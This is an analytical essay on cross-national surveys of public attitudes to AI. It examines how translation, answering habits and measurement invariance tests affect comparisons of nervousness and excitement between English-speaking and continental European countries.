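| Strongly disagree | Stimme überhaupt nicht zu | Do not agree at all |

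German has no everyday verb for "disagree" to pair with *zustimmen* ("agree"), so the translators negated *zustimmen*. The French labels in the fear survey also use negation, running from *tout à fait d'accord* ("completely agree") to *pas d'accord du tout* ("don't agree at all").

This may matter for people without a firm view. Someone who says "stimme eher nicht zu" only withholds agreement, whereas someone who says "somewhat disagree" states an opposing opinion. If some Germans therefore find it easier to reject a statement, they will agree less with everything on the list. When the Ipsos gap is broken down by country, Germany has the lowest tendency to agree, and France is also below average. This apparent national habit may partly come from the German and French scales.

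Every statement in the list has the same answer labels, so subtracting one statement's result from another's largely cancels the labels' effect. It does not cancel the effect of mistranslating a word in one of the statements, such as "nervous".

In 2013 the marketing researchers Bert Weijters, Maggie Geuens and Hans Baumgartner reported experiments in which people chose an answer more often when its label was a phrase they knew from everyday speech. If the label at the end of a scale sounds natural in one language and stilted in another, different numbers of people will choose it, even if the two phrases have the same literal meaning. A translator who aims only for equal intensity can therefore make the scales less comparable.

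Ipsos's published figures probably hide most of this effect, because they merge the two "agree" answers.

#### Rating emotions in a second language

Using a second language also affects survey answers, even when people understand every word. In nine studies published in 2011, Bart de Langhe and three colleagues found that people report stronger emotions on rating scales in a second language than in their native one. They called this the anchor contraction effect. Emotional words feel weaker in a second language, so people choose a higher point on the scale to express the same feeling.

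Suppose a Dutch speaker feels fairly angry about something. On a Dutch scale that ends in *heel boos* ("very angry"), they choose the step below because *heel boos* sounds too strong. On an English scale, they choose "very angry" because it sounds weaker to them.

The effect should carry over to Ipsos's format, in which people rate their agreement with a statement that names the emotion. If "nervous" feels mild to someone who learned English as a second language, "makes me nervous" is easier to agree with. The same would hold for "excited", so English questionnaires could raise the percentage agreeing with each statement among people who speak another language at home.

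Harzing found that people choose the middle of the scale more often in a second language, which seems to conflict with the 2011 studies. But those studies were about emotion words, while Harzing studied rating scales in general, where uncertainty about meaning makes people cautious. Ipsos's scale has no middle answer in any case.

Neither effect should matter where people answer in their native language.

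### Three comparisons that could separate language from country

#### Countries that may answer in English

If the English word "nervous" is unusually easy to agree with, people who answer in English outside the Anglosphere should also report high nervousness. India, Singapore and South Africa are possible test cases. In 2026, according to Ipsos, 63% of people were nervous in India, 58% in Singapore and 53% in South Africa, compared with a 32-country average of 50%.

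The first difficulty is that Ipsos's notes on method don't give the interview languages. They describe the samples in all three countries as more urban, better educated or richer than the population, so it is plausible that the questionnaire was in English.

The second difficulty is that people in these countries are also very excited about AI, so it is fairer to compare them with other countries where excitement is high. In 12 of the 32 countries, at least 60% of people were excited in 2026. The three possible English-language countries among them averaged 58% on nervousness and 69% on excitement. The other nine (China, Colombia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, South Korea, Thailand and Türkiye) averaged 48% and 71%. The three countries were therefore 10 points more nervous than the nine, though almost equally excited.

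That lead depends on which countries and years are compared. Without India it falls to 8 points, and in 2025 Singapore and South Africa together were only 1 point above the other countries, because South Africa was at 47% that year. In 2026 Thailand, where 61% were nervous, was above both.

Another reason India is a poor test case is that the apparent rise in nervousness there since 2024 may reflect a change of method. Ipsos published figures of 58% for 2023 and 51% for 2024, but its 2026 charts leave India's earlier figures blank, presumably because the company no longer considers them comparable. In 2023 it interviewed most of its Indian respondents face to face.

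Even a reliable lead could mean either that the English word is weak for everyone or that it is weak only for people who learned English as a second language. Ipsos would need to publish results by interview language and first language to separate these explanations.

#### French- and English-speaking Canadians

Canada offers a better test, because Ipsos polls English and French speakers there at the same time. If French speakers in Quebec answered like people in France, and English speakers like Americans, the gap would be more likely to come from language or culture than from national politics. But Ipsos publishes only a combined figure for Canada (67% nervous in 2026), not one for each language group.

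The national figure still gives a little evidence about French-speaking Canadians. About one Canadian in five mainly speaks French. If they were only as nervous as people in France (49%), about 71% or 72% of English-speaking Canadians would have to be nervous for the national average to be 67%. That would be higher than the figure for any country in the survey, including Australia (67%). This is possible, but it seems more likely that French-speaking Canadians are more nervous than the French.

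Anyone with access to the raw data could check this. A sample of 1,000 would include roughly 200 French speakers, so the margin of error for the difference between the two language groups would be about 9 points. The test could detect a gap as large as the one between the Anglosphere and continental Europe, but it could detect a 5-point gap only if Ipsos combined several years of data.

Quebec also differs from the rest of Canada in its news media, politics and history, so a difference between the groups would not prove the translation caused it. Finding no difference would be more informative, because it would mean that people reading a French questionnaire can be as nervous as their English-speaking neighbours, and that the French word does not lower the figure.

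#### One language in six countries

The Spanish-speaking countries allow the reverse comparison, between different societies that share a language. In Ipsos's 2026 figures, nervousness ranges only from 44% in Argentina to 52% in Spain, with Peru, Colombia, Chile and Mexico in between. Excitement ranges more widely, from 43% in Argentina to 65% in Peru. The six English-speaking countries show a similar pattern, with nervousness between 62% and 67% and excitement between 26% and 43%.

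Spain is closer to Mexico and Chile on nervousness than to Britain, which is 10 points higher than Spain. The three countries would cluster like this if a word shared by their questionnaires set the general level of agreement. But excitement also varies more than nervousness across all 32 countries (26% to 83%, against 30% to 67%), so some of the contrast between the two would appear whatever the language. France and Italy, whose questionnaires use other words, are also within 7 points of Spain. The clustering is therefore only weak evidence for a translation effect.

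### Team translation

The traditional check on a translation is back-translation. One person translates the questionnaire into Italian, another translates the Italian back into English, and the pollster compares the two English texts. This catches omissions and blunders, but it would miss *mi rendono nervoso*, because the second translator would write "make me nervous" and the two English texts would match.

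Many academic surveys, including the European Social Survey, use a team procedure known as TRAPD, which the survey methodologist Janet Harkness developed. The letters stand for its five steps:

1. **Translation.** Two or more translators separately translate the same questionnaire into their native language.
2. **Review.** The translators meet a reviewer who knows how survey questions work. They compare the drafts question by question and agree on a version, which may combine drafts or be new.
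3. **Adjudication.** A person with responsibility for the final text settles whatever the meeting left open and approves the questionnaire for testing.
4. **Pretesting.** Interviewers try it on a small number of people from the population, and the team revises the wording that causes trouble.
5. **Documentation.** At every stage the team records the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choices.

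One Italian translator might render Ipsos's nervousness statement with *mi rendono nervoso* and another with *mi preoccupano*, "worry me". At the review meeting, they would have to ask what Ipsos meant by "nervous", a question that does not come up in back-translation. If Ipsos meant apprehension, the team would reject *nervoso*. If it meant jitters, the team might keep the word and would then warn analysts in the documentation that it also suggests irritation in Italian.

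The procedure cannot provide an equivalent when a language has none. It also takes time and money, which is a serious obstacle for a company that polls 32 countries every year. Ipsos may well use something like it, but its public notes on method do not describe how it translates. Publishing the final questionnaires would at least let outsiders check the Polish and Dutch wording.

### Gallup's 48 test interviews

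Lau and Nugroho report that in November and December 2025, local interviewers pretested questions for Gallup's World Poll with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, including both users and non-users of AI. These were cognitive interviews, in which the interviewer asks how a person understood a question and arrived at an answer.

The interviewers first asked people what AI meant to them. Most described chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and business software that predicts outcomes. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as a general name for AI. Gallup then tried defining AI abstractly, as computers doing things that usually require human thinking, but this confused people more than it helped. The final definition lists common uses, such as writing text and creating images, and names tools familiar in each country.

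Gallup named different tools in different countries, instead of translating literally, to keep the meaning the same. One country's examples could still sound more useful or more threatening than another's. Lau and Nugroho say they will watch whether the definition produces comparable answers.

Ipsos's statement mentions "products and services using artificial intelligence", and many people do not know which those are. In 2026, an average of 43% said they knew, in both the six English-speaking countries and the nine continental ones. Most respondents in both groups must therefore have had something vaguer in mind when they answered the nervousness statement, perhaps a chatbot or a news story. The equal shares suggest that this vagueness does not itself create the gap between the groups, though people in different countries may still picture different things.

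Gallup also tested a question that asked whether thinking about the future of AI made people more hopeful or more worried. People gave more thoughtful answers to it than to other general questions about AI, but they objected to having to choose. An Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African participant was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but he was also uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid of what AI knows about people.

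Others wanted to separate their own prospects from other people's. A British participant was not very worried personally but worried about jobs, especially for people early in their careers. Some also felt differently about AI now and in the future. Gallup dropped the forced choice and settled on its separate yes/no questions.

The objections apply less to Pew's question, which has an "equally" answer. Gallup's format has no agreement scale, so translators don't need an equivalent for "somewhat disagree", but they still need one for "worried" in more than 140 countries. The tests averaged 12 interviews per country, so they could show that people misread a question, but not how often. None of the tests took place in continental Europe.

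## Tests of whether an attitude scale is equivalent across countries

Gallup used interviews to look for misunderstood questions. A statistical test can measure how much such questions distort a country's results, if all respondents answer several questions about the same attitude. When one of the questions means something different in Italian, Italians' answers to it will be inconsistent with their answers to the others.

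A set of questions has measurement invariance if it relates to the underlying attitude in the same way in every country. Countries can still get different scores on an invariant scale, but those scores are comparable, as Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*. They cite a 2014 review which found that few comparative studies in the social sciences checked for invariance before comparing countries.

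### Intercepts and loadings

The usual test assumes that an attitude, which nobody can observe directly, causes people's answers. For each statement:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The loading is the number of points by which the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is zero. The error covers everything else, such as a slip of the finger. Errors cancel out across a large sample, so for a whole country:

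average answer = intercept + loading × average attitude

A national habit of agreeing raises the intercepts of all the statements, while a badly translated word usually shifts the intercept of one.

Suppose average worry about AI is 2 in both country A and country B, and people in each country rate three statements from 1 to 5. The only difference is that the word for "nervous" is stronger in B's language, which lowers the intercept of the statement containing it by 0.6.

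| Statement | Loading | Intercept in A | Average in A | Intercept in B | Average in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes me nervous | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| AI worries me | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| I fear what AI will do | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| **All three** | | | **3.0** | | **2.8** |

Country B looks calmer by 0.2 points on the full scale and by 0.6 points in a poll that asks only the first question, but neither difference is real.

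A researcher who has answers to all three statements can detect the problem. If the intercepts were equal, the gap on each statement would be its loading times the gap in worry, so a real difference of 0.2 in worry would produce gaps of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.16. The actual gaps are 0.6, 0 and 0, which no difference in worry could produce if the intercepts were equal.

Without other items for comparison, researchers cannot tell what produced B's average of 2.4 on the first statement. It could come from an intercept of 0.4 and a worry of 2, from an intercept of 1.0 and a worry of 1.4, or from an intercept of 1.0, a worry of 2 and a loading of 0.7. Researchers therefore cannot test a single-item poll for invariance, however large its sample.

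The test can also miss a bias that affects every statement. If people in B scored 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 points lower on the three statements out of habit, the gaps would be exactly those expected from a real difference in worry of 0.5, and the scale would pass. Adding opposite statements, such as "I feel calm about AI", helps to expose this habit.

### Three levels of equivalence

Researchers test for invariance in steps, adding a requirement each time.

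| Level | What must be equal across countries | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements measure which attitude | No scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the attitude relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | National averages as well |

Equal loadings mean that one unit of worry has the same effect on answers in every country. A researcher can then test whether worry rises faster with age in Italy than in Sweden, even if the intercepts differ, because a different intercept shifts the answers of old and young people in a country by the same amount. Comparing average worry in the two countries also requires equal intercepts, because that shift would change the gap between the averages.

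A fourth level, strict invariance, also requires measurement errors to vary by the same amount in each country. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most studies skip it because comparing average attitudes doesn't require it. But Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show in *Does strict invariance matter?* that equal loadings and intercepts are not always enough when answers fall into ordered categories. They are enough for comparing underlying attitudes if the answers are graded and the model is correct, but not if the answers are yes/no.

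This matters for the percentage agreeing, which turns a graded answer into a yes or no. If people agree with a statement when their feeling, plus some random error, passes a fixed point half a standard deviation above the average, about 31% will agree. In a second country with the same average and fixed point, but answers spread 1.5 times as widely, 37% will agree, a 6-point gap due entirely to the spread.

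### How much misfit is too much

Every added requirement makes the model fit the answers a little worse, and researchers must decide how much worse is acceptable. The older method is a chi-square difference test, which checks whether the loss of fit is larger than chance would produce.

*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) used this method to compare areas in which AI is applied, not countries. The model with equal loadings just passed (p = 0.052), but the model with equal intercepts failed (p = 0.008). It passed when the researchers let two intercepts differ (p = 0.094).

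In large samples the chi-square test rejects models over trivial differences, so most researchers now use fit indices. The most common is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 when a model reproduces the pattern of answers well. Under a rule of thumb from a 2007 paper by Chen, a requirement fails if it lowers the CFI by more than 0.01. This cut-off is a convention, and a drop of 0.009 is hardly better than a drop of 0.011.

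### When some statements fail

Attitude scales rarely have equal intercepts across many countries. When intercepts differ, researchers can still compare countries using one of several methods, each with its own assumption.

One is partial invariance, which requires only two statements with equal loadings and intercepts. In the example above, the researcher would let the intercept for "nervous" differ and estimate worry from the other two statements, which correctly gives a gap of zero. Leitgöb and colleagues report that some studies found two statements too few, while a detailed 2019 simulation study found that partial invariance works well under various conditions. The method depends on choosing the right statements. If "worries me" and "fear" were the mistranslated ones, it would discard the only sound statement.

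Another method, which is Bayesian, lets loadings and intercepts differ slightly between countries. If the researcher assumes a variance of 0.01 for these differences, for example, about 95% of them are expected to be smaller than 0.2. The method works well for surveys with many small differences that cancel out, but badly when a difference is large or systematic, because it pulls the deviating value towards the average and distorts the others.

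Alignment, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, starts by giving each country its own loadings and intercepts. At that point, many combinations of national averages fit the answers equally well, because lower intercepts and a lower average attitude have the same effect. The method picks the combination that leaves most loadings and intercepts nearly equal and a few very different. In the example, it would give equal worry and one odd intercept, rather than a gap in worry and three odd intercepts. As a rule of thumb, it works if fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ. It can go wrong if the true pattern of differences is more complicated than the simplest one that fits.

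*Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) applied alignment to ratings of scientists in one set of 56 countries and regions and another of 34. In one of its analyses, only two places deviated on each question about competence. On whether scientists are expert, for example, they were Finland and Ukraine. The paper also cites a stricter standard from Cao (2026), under which approximate invariance is very unlikely even when the aligned averages explain 80% of the variation in intercepts between countries. A short list of deviating countries is therefore not enough to show that a ranking is reliable.

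The Bayesian method and alignment share a weakness when used to compare English-speaking with continental countries. If countries that read the same English text had one set of intercepts and the continental countries another, both methods would treat the larger group as the standard and the smaller one as outliers. Leitgöb and colleagues describe two newer methods that look for such clusters, mixture multigroup factor analysis and a tool called the Measurement Invariance Explorer. If these put the English-speaking countries in a cluster of their own, researchers could compare Australia with Canada but not with Germany.

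### Scales for attitudes to AI

Psychologists have written several multi-item scales for attitudes to AI, but have mostly tested them one country at a time.

The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, by Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway, has 20 statements in two parts, for positive and negative attitudes. In *GAAIS-J*, Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) translated it into Japanese and tested it on 3,689 people. They found the same two parts, but only after dropping one statement and allowing some of the others to be related in ways the basic model doesn't include. This is informal evidence for the first level of equivalence. It can't support a comparison of Japanese and British averages, because the researchers did not fit one model to both countries.

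Papers about translated scales often report reliability instead, usually as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a scale's statements correlate. For a Chinese version of the Schepman–Rodway scale, *Mechanisms of nurses' AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing* reports an alpha of 0.90 for the whole scale and about 0.95 for each part. High reliability is not evidence of equal intercepts, because subtracting 0.6 from every answer about nervousness in the example above leaves the correlations unchanged, and alpha would be the same in both countries.

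Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues wrote a much shorter scale in German, Chinese and English, with two statements about accepting AI and three about fearing it. They found a similar two-part structure in Germany, China and Britain, which is the first level of equivalence and does not permit a comparison of averages. The acceptance part could hardly reach a higher level, because partial invariance needs two statements that work the same way across countries and it has only two. If one of them works differently in China, the data can't show which.

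The German reliabilities in *A chatbot-based intervention with ELME to improve stress and health-related parameters* were also modest, at 0.65 for acceptance and 0.66 for fear. That study used the scale's 11 answer options, while *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* used five. Leitgöb and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the number of options alone broke invariance, so results from the two versions are not comparable even within one country.

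Later studies have translated the scales into new languages more often than they have compared countries. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, translated the 12-item ATTARI-12 scale for Chinese students and tested it on 920 of them, comparing men with women and students in different disciplines. *Adaptation and Psychometric Properties of an Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence Scale (AIAS-4)* describes a Spanish version, for nurses in Peru, of a four-item scale that its developers had validated in Britain and the United States. Two bilingual translators each translated the scale and then agreed on one text, which others translated back into English.

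*Conditional Values* (2026) uses samples from 24 countries to relate people's views of AI to their other attitudes. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 170 of 192 components that had enough answers in every country, the results barely changed (a correlation of 0.994 with the originals). When they kept only the 16 samples whose fieldwork began in 2024, the correlation was 0.935. The researchers state that these checks do not establish invariance between languages.

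### Support for military AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a study of military AI, provides a cross-country test that includes both English-speaking and continental European countries. It surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

Ipsos recruited the respondents from its online panel and interviewed them between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with quotas for age, sex and region. It excluded 1,388 people for answering too quickly or giving the same answer to every question in a grid, and another 241 for failing two of three attention checks. The researchers wrote the questionnaire in German. Ipsos translated it into English and then from English into the other languages, so Britons and Americans also answered a translation.

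People rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images. The others were lethal, ending with a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The survey also asked for agreement, again from 1 to 7, with four statements about AI's benefits to society and four about its risks. The averages were:

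| Country | Support for military AI | AI's benefits | AI's risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 4.61 | 4.37 | 5.39 |
| Finland | 4.79 | 4.11 | 5.07 |
| Germany | 4.83 | 4.25 | 4.91 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.55 | 5.30 |
| France | 4.97 | 4.25 | 5.43 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 4.45 | 4.99 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 4.69 | 5.28 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.00 | 5.12 |
| China | 5.39 | 5.24 | 4.56 |

The autonomous system had the least support in every country, and Britain was the only country where its average (3.89) fell below the middle of the scale.

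#### The invariance test

Jungherr and colleagues tested the six military items first as a measure of one attitude, then as a measure of separate attitudes towards lethal and non-lethal uses. The table shows the CFI at each level.

| Requirement | One attitude | Two attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure | 0.982 | 0.987 |
| Equal loadings | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Equal intercepts | 0.965 | 0.977 |
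| Equal errors | 0.940 | 0.958 |

Both versions easily passed the test of equal loadings. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.015 in the one-attitude version, which failed, and by 0.009 in the other, which just passed.

The answers from Britain and China show why the first version failed. Britain is 0.42 points below China on satellite images and 1.09 below on the autonomous system. If a single attitude lay behind all six items, the gaps should be roughly similar across them. The two-attitude version allows for uneven gaps because British support can be lower for lethal uses in particular.

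That description may well be right, but the two attitudes correlate at 0.96, so the data hardly distinguish them. Jungherr and colleagues advise treating the national averages as approximate. The ranking in the first column of the country table uses all six items together, which is the version that failed.

An invariance test also can't account for people who give no answer. The share who chose "cannot assess" ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. Across all nine countries, 1,097 people rated none of the six uses, and they tended to be older, less educated and less convinced of AI's benefits. In their main models, the researchers filled the gaps with values predicted from each person's other answers. The simple averages leave out people who gave no answer, which probably makes France look more favourable than it is.

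#### Population make-up and the rest

Differences between countries accounted for 4.8% of the variation in support for military AI, close to the 5–7% for the ISSP's questions. Jungherr and colleagues then asked how much of this difference arises because countries have different mixes of people.

Adding each person's age, sex, education and attitudes to the model reduced the variance between countries from 0.079 to 0.041, or by 48%. A typical country was about 0.28 points from the overall average before this adjustment and 0.20 points after. About half of the variation between countries therefore reflects differences in their populations, for example that more people in China than in Finland expect AI to bring benefits. The other half could come from anything the model leaves out, including national politics, translation and habits in answering surveys.

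Belief in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor of support for military AI. Support was 0.45 points higher for each extra point on that scale, and 0.17 points higher for each extra point on a scale of hawkishness, which measures acceptance of military force. Moral opposition to machines deciding over life and death did not predict support in general, but it did predict lower support for the autonomous system.

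The 48% is probably too high as an estimate of real differences in population. People rated AI's benefits and military AI on similar seven-point scales in the same questionnaire. If people in one country choose high numbers on every scale, their optimism about AI will appear in the model to explain their high support for military AI, and the 48% will include differences in answering habits as well as in population make-up.

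Two unexpected results fit this suspicion. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted that people who saw more risk in AI, and those with more confidence in the international order, would support military AI less, but both groups supported it slightly more. The researchers suggest that people who find AI dangerous may want their own country to have it, or may regard it as important. A tendency to choose high numbers would also produce both results.

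#### A German questionnaire with stronger words

The study's supplement reports invariance tests only for the military items, not for the statements about AI's benefits and risks. But it prints the questionnaire in every language, so a rough check of those statements is possible.

Two of the four risk statements are stronger in German than in English. The English version says that AI "is likely to cause" widespread job displacement and unemployment, while the German says that it will destroy many jobs and lead to high unemployment. The English also says that unchecked AI development "could pose" existential threats, while the German says that it will be an existential threat. The French, Italian, Spanish and Finnish versions follow the softer English wording.

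Germany's average is within 0.05 points of the average for France, Italy, Spain and Finland on the two equally worded statements, which are about losing control over our lives and about parties manipulating voters. It is lower on the two more strongly worded statements, by 0.72 points for jobs and 0.33 for existential threats. Britain scores 0.48 points higher than Germany on the whole risk scale, but only 0.23 higher on the two equally worded statements.

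Germans may really worry less about jobs, but unequal intercepts would also produce this pattern. A reader who saw only the finished scale would conclude that Germans are the least worried of the seven Western publics in the survey.

### The dispute over failed tests

The levels that the various scales have reached are:

| Scale | Groups compared | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Schepman and Rodway, 20 items | Separate national versions | Similar structure, without a joint test |
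| Sindermann and colleagues, 5 items | Germany, China, Britain | Similar structure |
| Threats of AI | Areas of application | Equal loadings, some equal intercepts |
| Military AI as one attitude | Nine countries | Equal loadings |
| Military AI as two attitudes | Nine countries | Equal intercepts, narrowly |

On a strict reading, only the last of these would justify comparing national averages, and most published rankings of countries would be invalid.

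Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) reject that reading in *Non-invariance?*. They argue that scales often fail the test for an arithmetic reason. Answers have a highest and a lowest value, so when a country's average is close to either one, people's answers can't differ much, and the statements can't correlate as they do elsewhere.

If people in two countries answer yes or no to the same two statements, the share who agree with each one limits how strongly the answers can correlate. If 50% of people in one country agree with each statement, the same people may agree with both, and the correlation can be as high as 1. If 90% in the other country agree with the first and 50% with the second, at least 40% must agree with only the first, and the correlation can't exceed 0.33. The loadings would then differ between the two countries even if everyone understood the statements in the same way.

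Welzel and colleagues also argue that a scale's failure on the test does little harm in practice. Their scale of emancipative values, such as support for personal freedom and equality, relates to other national characteristics as theory predicts, whether or not it is invariant. Welzel had earlier made a similar argument in a reply to a critic, which Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*. He complained that researchers discard useful measures because the answers lack "internal coherence", despite the measures' strong links to the things they ought to predict.

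Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply to Welzel's side with three objections. First, Welzel's side treats a value scale like a price index, which adds up separate components that need not move together. Meuleman and colleagues see too little theoretical reason for this, and point out that it makes a scale harder to check. Second, they argue that statistical models for ordered categories already handle answers near the end of a scale. Third, they regard the argument from predicted links as circular, because comparing those links across countries already assumes that the scores are comparable.

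In a separate critique, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) agree that researchers shouldn't rely narrowly on one test, but argue that a scale can correlate with other measures as expected and still be biased. This could happen with attitudes to AI. Excitement about AI is higher in poorer countries, where people may also be more likely to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. If that tendency inflated scores, the scale would correlate with national income as theory predicts, but the correlation would be partly an artefact.

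In their reply, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) repeat that the artefact is mathematically unavoidable when national averages differ widely, and that invariance tests don't deserve their unquestioned authority.

Welzel and colleagues are persuasive about what a failed test means. It shows that something differs between countries, which may not be how people understand the questions. They are much less persuasive about averages. Their evidence concerns links with other variables, and a shifted intercept can leave such links intact while moving a country several places in a ranking. (Leitgöb and colleagues, whose review supplies most of the methods above, are not neutral, since three of them also signed Meuleman's reply.)

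The arithmetic argument is also weak for the countries compared here. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, the shares agreeing that AI made them nervous or excited, or had more benefits than drawbacks, lay between 26% and 67% in all 15 English-speaking and continental countries, well away from 0% or 100%. If a scale were not invariant across these countries, the more likely causes would be translation, response habits or real differences in what people associate with AI.

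### National averages from single questions

Ipsos, Pew and YouGov publish answers to single questions, so their headline figures can't be formally tested for equivalence. Ipsos's three statements allow a rough check. If all three reflected one attitude about equally strongly, the gaps between the English-speaking and continental countries would be about the same size, but the 18-point gap on nervousness is far larger than the other two.

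So either the intercept for "nervous" differs between the groups by about 13 points, or nervousness is a separate attitude from enthusiasm. The scales described above support the second explanation, since Schepman and Rodway's scale and Sindermann's both have a positive and a negative part. If that is right, Ipsos measures the negative attitude with only one statement and has no other to check it against.

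The risk statements in the military survey provide a partial check. Britain and the United States average 0.19 points higher on them than France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which is about 0.16 of the standard deviation between individuals. On Ipsos's nervousness statement in 2026, the first two countries averaged 63% and the other four 47%, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations if nervousness follows a bell curve. The English-speaking countries are more worried in both surveys, but the gap on the four statements about risks to society is less than half the gap on the single statement about personal nervousness.

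Unequal intercepts could be large enough to matter for a gap of that size. Germany's shortfall on the strongly worded jobs statement is also about 0.4 standard deviations. If the wording caused all of it, a single translation choice shifted a national average by as much as the whole gap in nervousness between those two groups of countries. It is less plausible that translation caused the same shift in four languages at once. Jungherr and colleagues' data would allow a proper test, because they put four risk statements to 7,000 people in two English-speaking and five continental countries. That is enough to estimate how far each intercept differs and how much of the gap remains after accounting for those differences.

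## Studies of why countries differ

Answering habits, sampling and translation can account for part of the gap in nervousness between English speakers and continental Europeans, but probably not all of it. Pollsters and social scientists have offered several reasons why some publics are warier of AI than others, though most were trying to explain why rich countries are wary and poorer ones enthusiastic. A factor that explains why Canadians are warier than Indonesians may not explain why Canadians and Belgians differ.

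In every Ipsos wave since 2023, the gap between English-speaking countries and continental Europe has been large for nervousness about AI and small for excitement. An explanation of the gap also has to account for this difference. A factor that made English speakers more pessimistic about AI in every respect should have produced a large gap on both measures.

### Trust in government to regulate AI

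In Ipsos's 2025 survey, 31% of Americans said they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in 30 countries, compared with 81% in Singapore. Matt Carmichael of Ipsos wrote that this low trust could account for some of the nervousness about AI in the United States, and that people in many of the countries most excited about AI also trusted their governments.

The second observation is right. Calculated from the published national figures, the correlation between trust and excitement is 0.71. But the correlation between trust and nervousness is 0.04, which is practically nothing. Some of the countries behind that result are:

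| Country | Trust government to regulate AI, % | Nervous, % | Excited, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Poland | 61 | 40 | 49 |
| Germany | 49 | 46 | 45 |
| Ireland | 49 | 64 | 41 |
| Japan | 32 | 29 | 46 |
| United States | 31 | 64 | 38 |

A national tendency to agree with statements would inflate the correlation between trust and excitement, and could hide a real negative link between trust and nervousness. But trust still has a correlation of 0.55 with excitement minus nervousness, and the subtraction largely cancels that tendency. So trust probably does go with a warmer view of AI across the 30 countries.

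Western countries where more people trust their government also tend to have fewer people who are nervous about AI, as expected. The correlation is −0.62 across the survey's five English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland and the United States) and ten continental European ones (Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland) taken together. An average of 41% trusted their government in the English-speaking countries and 49% in the continental ones.

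But that 8-point difference in trust is too small to explain much of the 15-point gap in nervousness. Among the ten continental countries, 10 points less trust goes with about 4 points more nervousness, so 8 points less would predict a gap of about 3 points. Even that estimate depends heavily on Hungary and Poland, the least and most trusting of the ten. Ireland and Germany have equal trust but differ by 18 points on nervousness, while Ireland and the United States differ by 18 points on trust but are equally nervous.

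The survey by Pew Research Center (2025) gives this idea less support. Greece fits, with little trust and much concern, but Australians were just as concerned and most of them trusted their country. Trust was also higher on average in the English-speaking group, so by this account English speakers should have been less concerned. The wording may explain why the Ipsos and Pew results differ. Ipsos asked about "the government", which may bring the party in power to mind, while Pew asked about the country. In the Ipsos survey, 46% of Australians expressed trust, compared with 65% in Pew's.

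### National income and economic hopes

An article on the Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research, compares Ipsos's figures on the benefits of AI with national income. In every country with a GDP per head below $36,000, adjusted for local prices, people expected more benefits than drawbacks. People in richer countries were the most cautious, except in Singapore. The article also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found that workers in more developed countries expected less economic benefit from AI.

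That study's suggested reasons all concern development. Poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise and make up for missing skills. Workers in richer countries know more about information technology, including its dangers, and more of them do the service work that generative AI can automate.

Similarly, Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, from a survey of 47 countries, reports that 39% of people in advanced economies trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) used the same survey for 37 countries and found that where senior professionals earn more, a smaller share of people tended to think AI's benefits exceed its risks (a correlation of −0.44). That share had a stronger, positive correlation (0.64) with the ratio of junior professionals' pay to the minimum wage, which the paper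 uses as a measure of inequality. People in unequal countries may hope that AI will let them do work now reserved for the well trained.

Senior salaries account for about 19% of the variation between countries and pay inequality for about 41% (the squares of their correlations).

None of this explains the differences between rich English-speaking countries and rich continental European ones. Switzerland has a higher income per head than Britain, Canada or Australia, yet 50% of the Swiss were nervous about AI in 2025, compared with 61–67% in those three countries. New Zealand and Italy have broadly similar incomes but were 20 points apart in 2026. Income does affect how much people have heard about AI, though. Pew Research Center found that about half of adults in Germany, France, Japan and the United States had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. But Germans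 and Americans were 21 points apart on concern, although they had heard about the same amount.

Carmichael thought that "perhaps the most compelling reason" for national differences in enthusiasm was the economic outlook, since the most excited countries were also the most likely to think AI would improve their economies. (Ipsos had also considered each country's median age and found that it was not the main factor.) But expecting AI to help the economy is already a favourable opinion of AI, so the two answers partly measure the same attitude. A better test would use a question about the economy that doesn't mention AI.

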